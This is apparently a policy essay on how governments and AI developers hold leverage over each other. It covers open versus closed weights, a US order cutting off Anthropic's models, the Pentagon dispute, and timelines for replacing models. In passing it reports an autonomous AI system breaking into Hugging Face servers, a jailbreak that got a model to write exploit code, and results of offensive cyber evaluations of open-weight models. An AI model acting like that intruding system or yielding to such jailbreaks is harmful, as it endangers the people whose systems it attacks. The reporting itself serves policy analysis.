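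AI Frontiers makes the argument more sharply, warning of "digital feudalism", in which public agencies and small businesses have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Customers of a closed model have to trust the company to keep its promises of privacy or continued access, while open weights give them their own copy of the model. When Anthropic shut off two models in 2026 after a restriction on foreign nationals, a hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it.

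In July 2026, Hugging Face staff wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI system that had broken into some of the company's servers. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

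Some of these advocates have money at stake. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points out that Microsoft can profit from open models by hosting them on its cloud. But *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), by a researcher at the Stimson Center, a policy institute, raises the same concern about concentration, arguing that export controls and restricted releases may put too much power in the hands of a few companies and US agencies.

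But a ruler gets the same protection as the hospital. If an interior ministry downloads GLM-5.2 to profile protesters, no provider's filter will block it, and the evidence will stay on the ministry's servers. AI Frontiers itself acknowledges that keeping a model closed lets a company suspend unauthorised users such as the Chinese army. Publishing weights so that an incident responder can avoid mistaken refusals necessarily lets a secret police force avoid justified ones too.

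Advocates can answer that outsiders can inspect an open model, which is a real advantage where courts work. Suppose the police arrest someone because a model confused two people with the same name. If a judge makes the police reveal which model they used, an expert for the defence can run the same weights on the same report and show the mistake. With a closed model, the expert might need the developer's help, and the developer might already have retired that version. However, outsiders who inspect a published model learn little about how a ministry has altered its copy or what it asks the model, and a ruler who controls the courts can keep both secret.

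A stronger answer is that one more release may hardly change what a repressive government can do. Models that anyone can download can already translate calls and pick names out of reports. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, the founder of the open-source website system Drupal proposes that a government block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Under this test, the risk of routine surveillance would not justify blocking most releases, because police forces would still have the models they already use.

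But the test counts only mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm, and a ruler can tighten control over a population gradually. Perhaps no single release would qualify, even if several together let a ministry replace most of the clerks who could have objected. The test also suits surveillance better than war or hacking, where a newer model may give a government something it could not get before.

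Whether publication does more good than harm therefore depends a lot on what else restrains the government that downloads the model. If a country has independent courts and a free press, protection against a foreign company's decisions may be worth losing the developer's power to refuse. But the developer may be one of the last parties able to refuse a ruler who has already silenced the judges and journalists. Publishing the weights ends the developer's power to refuse in both countries, because both governments can download the same file.

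## Governments that can command or punish the developer

A developer that keeps its weights can refuse a customer, but it must obey the law where it is based. Its home government may be able to order it to cut a customer off or to keep serving one. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, and less than five hours later the models had stopped working for everyone.

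### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict filters. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the next 24 hours from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies also called. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic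 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not describe.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, with penalties for disobedience, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

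The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer may know an account's payment card and network address, but neither establishes the user's nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's older models still worked.

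The order even reduced the US government's own access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic espionage, learned that Friday they would lose the model. The agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

### What the government said it feared

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic and reporters that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

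Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but it also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

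An official gave a second reason that had less to do with the jailbreak, saying the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. If that was the real aim, no quick repair to the filters would have satisfied the administration. A person familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic for being overconfident and said the order would never have come if the company had paused the release itself.

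The legal basis was new. Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide ban on every foreigner before.

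The department also treated using a model through an API as an export, even though the user never receives the weights. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

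Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed the order the same evening. An order of doubtful legality can therefore be as effective as a lawful one until a court rules on it. In this case, the government withdrew the order within three weeks.

### How service came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would be using it.

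The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

When the models came back, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic was already doing some of this. It is hard to tell which promises, if any, were conditions of the release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the Commerce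 Department, particularly about foreign users.

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required such approval, since an executive order of 2 June had made pre-release government testing voluntary. One person who spoke to Axios called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion, because in late June it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request.

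### What allied governments lost

The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Project Glasswing had by then grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. When Mythos 5 became available again, American organisations got it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for the other organisations.

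Allies kept access to the older Claude models and everything that other companies sold. Having to use Claude Opus 4.8 for 18 days would hardly have mattered to an office that translates documents. A team searching a power grid's software for flaws lost more, since attackers might find those flaws first. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

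The larger loss was confidence that the service would stay available. Tom's Hardware reported that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a "wake-up call". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the United States can cut off allied users' access to a leading model overnight, and predicted that more countries would build their own models or rely on open weights. A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for what they called a fully sovereign model.

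Access remained uncertain after the order ended. In September the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic reportedly made that decision, so it isn't clear that Washington was involved.

A foreign ministry with a sealed copy or downloaded weights would have kept its model throughout June. The order might have made it illegal for an American company to send engineers or a newer version, but neither the US government nor the developer would have had control over the copy the ministry already held.

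When a government uses an American company's API, an assessor has to consider what the US government wants as well as what the company wants, since the two may disagree. A developer might want to stop an allied ministry from profiling protesters while the State Department wants to keep the ally happy. Or the US government might order the developer to cut off the ministry in a trade dispute unrelated to how the ministry uses the model. Farrell and Newman expected states to use companies' networks in this way. A customer can therefore lose its service even if it has done everything the developer asks.

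### Refusing the Pentagon

A government has more ways to pressure a developer in its own country, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested several of them. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and it thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete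 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" wording.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders. He said this would force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

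The two threats contradicted each other, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A supply chain designation takes business away from a company, whereas the Defense Production Act could force it to do business it does not want. The government did not invoke the act, so no court has decided whether the act can make a developer abandon its usage policy.

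Forcing the developer to comply would have changed little for the military's sealed copies of Claude, where the ban was only a contract clause. It would have mattered more for the next version. If a model refuses a task because of its training, engineers have to retrain it. A government that orders them to do this against their will has to judge whether they have done it well, and staff may resign.

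Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which work for the Pentagon, from continuing to sell Claude through their clouds. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court in Washington that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

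Trump also warned that if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. The government was punishing the company for the terms it had set and threatening harsher punishment if it left early.

Talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". In April, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos while Anthropic was suing the government.

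### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth made two designations under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the challenge to the designation under the older defence statute went to Judge Lin in California, along with the challenge to the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. Disputes under the other law go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

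| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 statute on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
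| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, and that the law did not let him ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She noted, though, that the department is free to choose its suppliers.

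The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify the designation.

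Those two judges formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 law. Because they read "manipulate" broadly, they did not have to find any intent to harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the company did not fit the law's definition.

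The different wording explains much, but not all, of the split. The majority also held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that he had used the other designation to punish speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

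The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, Anthropic has won protection against the broadest penalties but remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. If the September ruling stands, a developer's influence over its own models can itself justify excluding it. A company known to refuse things would be easier to exclude, because officials could cite its refusals as a reason to distrust it.

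Both cases depended on judges who could rule against a president. A developer in a country without such judges would have had nobody to appeal to, and would probably have given in before the deadline.

A foreign government usually has fewer ways to punish a developer than the developer's home government does, but it may be able to fine a local subsidiary, block the service or threaten employees who live there. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer has an office or data centre, or its staff have family, within the government's reach.

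### Taking away the right to withdraw

Punishing a company after it refuses is slow and can end in court. A government with enough buying power can instead try to make refusal a breach of contract. In March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration drafted a purchasing clause for AI that would give the US government an "irrevocable" licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose. The agency issued a revised draft in June.

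An irrevocable licence is one that the supplier has no right to cancel. A developer that granted one to an agency could not end it because the agency was using the model for lawful but repressive surveillance. If the developer hosts the model, it would still be able to close the agency's account, but the agency could then ask a judge to order the service restored. If the agency has a sealed copy, the clause mainly protects it from a lawsuit.

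A licence to use one system does not obviously oblige a company to train the next one or hand it over, so the developer might keep its remaining leverage, the ability to withhold future versions, unless the contract also promises upgrades. A government that can change the law, or whose lawyers will interpret it generously, can also widen what counts as "lawful" use under the licence after the developer has signed.

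A draft isn't binding, so the terms that matter are those in the contract an agency signed, including any it took over from a reseller. The administration can also use the simpler method of ending contracts. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June required agencies to do this with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive doesn't force a developer to serve anyone, but a company that wants these contracts has to give up its restrictions first.

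There is a respectable argument for giving governments this power. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and it is a problem for an army if it might lose a tool because a company dislikes an order. Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It also supports letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. But the argument depends on courts and elections still restraining the government. Where they don't, an irrevocable licence mostly removes the developer as one of the last outsiders who might object.

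### Whether a developer would carry out the threat

Anthropic lost a large customer and faced months of litigation because it refused, so at least one developer will give up business rather than accept certain terms. It had also made it difficult for itself to back down. Amodei had publicly called for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies, and the company told the department that giving up its restrictions would defeat its founding purpose. Many of its employees might have left if it had signed.

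But Anthropic did not try to withdraw Claude. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. After the break, he offered to keep providing the models at nominal cost until the move was complete. He also confirmed that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the military operation its executive had asked about.

Anthropic's case shows that a developer may refuse to widen what a government is allowed to do with its model. It offers little evidence about whether a company that ran the servers would cut off a ministry in the middle of its work. Anthropic could not have switched off the military's sealed copies, so it never had to decide whether to. Withdrawing would have meant recalling engineers and withholding new versions during a war, while the president threatened criminal consequences.

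Companies that did cut someone off took less political risk, and none suddenly withdrew a system that its own government depended on. Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit but kept working with the defence ministry. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies, which the US government was happy to see excluded. After thousands of employees protested, Google promised in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but it completed the existing contract.

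A developer considering such a step would have to expect several kinds of loss:

- It would lose the contract and probably future ones, from other agencies too.
- The government could retaliate through licences, investigations or export controls. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the June order came, and Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could have stood in the way.
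- Other customers might wonder whether they were next. A bank that agrees with the decision may still want a second supplier.
- People who had done nothing wrong could suffer if the model also handled benefits or hospital records.

The benefit, by contrast, is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. If a rival takes over the work within weeks, the developer may have suffered all these losses to cause a short delay. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

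A government will make roughly the same calculation. Suppose a ministry values a programme for profiling protesters at 10, in arbitrary units, and puts the loss of the model at 40. It should stop the programme only if it thinks the chance of being cut off exceeds 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. If a rival's model would reduce the loss to 12, the chance would have to exceed 83 per cent. Few governments would put it that high after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

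The ministry can also reduce the chance itself by threatening to retaliate. It may not need to make the threat, because developers watch how governments treat their competitors. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the June order. Employees may encourage their companies to resist. Some from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company adopted Anthropic's terms as a result.

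### Why the threat usually works only once

If a developer threatens to withdraw and then does nothing, the government will find its next threat harder to believe. If the developer does withdraw, the government has to find another supplier, and once it has one, the developer has no service left to withdraw. The developer can offer to come back, but officials who have been through one cut-off will probably keep the replacement ready.

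Cutting off one government could weaken a developer's leverage over all the others. Allied politicians began calling for alternatives after the June cut-off, even though Anthropic had opposed it and had done nothing to offend them. If Anthropic had itself chosen to cut off a government, its remaining government customers would have had a stronger reason to demand sealed copies or irrevocable licences.

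Smaller measures lose their effect more slowly. A developer could suspend one police unit's account without cutting off the tax office, or refuse a new kind of use while continuing the old ones, roughly as Anthropic did. It could also publish in advance how it will respond to a confirmed abuse, which would make its response unsurprising and backing down embarrassing. Several developers could agree on the same limits so that each would be harder to replace, though competition law and rivalry make such an agreement difficult.

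## Estimating how long a government could manage without the model

The more a ministry would lose without the model, the more seriously it takes a threat to cut off its access. In the last example, the loss was 40 units without a good substitute and 12 with one. An assessor has to estimate this loss from how the ministry uses the model, how long a replacement would take and how good the replacement would be.

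### From monthly loss to leverage

The calculation has two steps:

threatened loss = (monthly loss while cut off × months to replace the model) + switching cost + lasting loss from a weaker substitute

leverage = threatened loss × chance that the developer carries out the threat

The switching cost covers engineers, new contracts and retraining. The lasting loss is what the government keeps losing after the switch because the replacement is worse. A government gives in when meeting the developer's demand would harm it less than losing the model.

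Suppose the ministry loses 5 units for each month without the model and needs six months to replace it. It loses another 4 in switching and 6 over the following years because the substitute is weaker. The threatened loss is 30 + 4 + 6, or 40, which gives the earlier threshold of 25 per cent for a programme worth 10. If a nearly equal rival model could take over in one month, the loss might be 5 + 4 + 3, or 12, and the threshold would be 83 per cent.

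The number of months usually matters most and is hard to know, so an assessor should work with a range. With three months instead of six, the ministry would lose 25 and give way above 40 per cent. With twelve, it would lose 70 and give way above 14 per cent.

For routine office work, an estimate of the monthly loss can start from the hours the model saves. If it saves 2,000 officials three hours a week each, a ministry without it would lose the equivalent of about 150 full-time clerks. The ministry could borrow staff or let reports pile up. If the model processes intercepted calls that nobody else has time to hear, the government may have no such fallback. The estimate should also reflect what the person in charge cares about. A ruler may not mind late pension letters but may mind very much if the security police lose a tool.

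Officials may not know how long they could manage without the model. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to ban Claude, it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used the model (Defense One, *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*).

The first term shrinks if the ministry restores its work gradually. If it restores an equal share each month, it loses about 15 over the six months instead of 30. Advance notice also shrinks the term, because the ministry can prepare while the old model still runs. A sealed copy keeps working, so the term drops to zero. The ministry would then lose only 10, which is what the programme is worth to it. Even if it were certain the threat would be carried out, the threat would barely be enough to deter it.

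### Pride, precedent and days that matter

A government may refuse a demand it could easily meet because it does not want to be seen giving in. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider, he wrote that US forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The Pentagon's spokesman had just denied that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons. If that was true, Anthropic's two restrictions would have barely constrained the department, yet it chose months of disruption over accepting them. The case is an imperfect test of the formula, since Anthropic was not threatening to withdraw. But it suggests that officials may care more about the precedent than about the particular restriction,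 because a department that accepts one supplier's terms can expect the next supplier to ask for some too.

The formula also gives every month without the model the same weight. Losing the model for three days of an offensive could hurt an army more than losing it for a quiet year, and a replacement that arrived a month later would be too late to help. An interior ministry could be in the same position during an election or a mass protest.

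The chance of a cut-off also depends on how much damage it would do. A developer will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that also runs hospital records, so threats of the most harmful cut-offs are often the least believable. An assessor who multiplies the worst imaginable loss by a probability based on the company's general reputation for firmness will overestimate the expected loss.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

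The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public evidence on how long replacement takes. Just before the break, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military could need three months or longer to regain access to such a powerful tool on its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability.

Installing another model was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it "simple", and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the swap at minutes. The rest was slower:

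- Engineers had to reconfigure the data going into the model and work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.
- Testers had to check that the replacement behaved as the military expected.
- Security officials had to approve it for classified systems. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months".
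- Staff had to learn a new model's faults. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts went badly and which answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn worried that they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Work on replacing Claude started slowly. In early March the military was reportedly still using it in the war with Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations off Claude (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were also calling small defence start-ups.

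Some offices moved faster than the required 180 days. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that everything on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence, had moved "months ago". In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

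The whole job therefore took about seven months, so the twelve-month estimate was too long for the department as a whole. If Michael is right about Maven, the three-month estimate may have been close for the most important system.

Other governments could replace a model much faster or slower than the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI already held Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and according to Lauren Kahn, staff mostly used Claude like a chatbot on top of existing software, which is easier to replace than an agent. But the department was also fighting a war and working on classified networks, and it had little reason to finish early because it could keep using Claude during the switch. A ministry that lost its model overnight would probably hurry its approvals, but it would have to work without the model until a replacement was ready. A reasonable first guess is a few weeks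 for an office that only uses a chat app, and three to nine months for a model built into classified software.

The episode provides less evidence about the lasting loss. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the fight with Anthropic, so it would have been hard for him to say otherwise. Another US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official attributed the difference to the military platform's lack of API access and agents, not to the models it offered.

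### How good the substitutes are

A rival's closed model may be just as good, but its developer can also refuse to supply the government, or its home government can order it to refuse. No company can withdraw open-weight models after release, so the government can fall back on them. Its lasting loss is therefore roughly limited to the capability lag, the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

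Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November, and the lag will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

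Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. That lag amounts to 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking and cyber defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag of 6 to 7 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar range, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

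| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, from China, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
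| Barry | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is the easiest to translate into the work a model can do. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla found that either kind of model was adequate for tasks under eight hours. Most of what a clerk does with a police report takes far less time.

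These lags may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some testers run open-weight models through outside hosts that may serve them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Even if the true lag were eight months, a ministry that fell back on open weights would be using something like the best model from eight months earlier. Unlike a frozen copy, the fallback would also improve, because the ministry could download each new release.

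### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

A model's average lag can be much smaller than its lag on the tasks a particular agency cares about. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on hacking. By Raschka's measure, that model was 95 days behind the closed frontier at release.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. The hardest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. In "The Last Ones", a model has to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

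| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

A military hacking unit that had to replace a leading closed model with Kimi K3 that summer would have lost its ability to do the hardest work. It would still have had a model that could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in.

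The evaluators called these results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The evaluators also switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on, and a closed model that refuses to write an attack is less useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is now several months old, and Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

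### The hardware for a local copy

Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A government can therefore run the model itself if it has the necessary hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on what countries without leading AI developers can do about their dependence.

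At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them alone takes 18 H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The host also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, and longer texts need more. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a ministry would probably buy three servers with 24 chips in total, which would leave 520 gigabytes for working memory. At the early-2025 price of $25,000 each, the chips would cost $600,000. Eight newer chips with 288 gigabytes each would also hold the model and leave ample working memory.

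Suppose each long conversation needs 5 gigabytes. One set of three servers could then handle about 100 at once, though perhaps not quickly. If 5 per cent of officials are waiting for an answer at any moment, one set would serve a ministry of 2,000. A government with 100,000 users would need 50 sets, or 1,200 chips costing about $30 million. Most states can afford that, but they may have to wait for delivery or an export licence. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for leading AI systems.

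Sorting police reports doesn't need a model this large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a single H100. Within days, a ministry could have a small model running for most of its clerks and keep the large one for work that needs it.

Running costs are unlikely to stop a government either. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices.

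### How dependence deepens

A ministry's reliance on one model often begins with a decision unrelated to AI, such as which cloud provider to use. The Pentagon put Claude on its classified networks partly because it was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the department's joint cloud system. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft's. The Pentagon's choice of cloud had therefore narrowed its choice of model before anyone compared the models' answers.

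Security approval narrows the options further. Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, and for over a year Claude was the only leading model on classified networks. An official who preferred another model could not simply try it there. Each new tool that engineers connected to Claude also gave the department more reason to keep using it, and more to test if it switched models.

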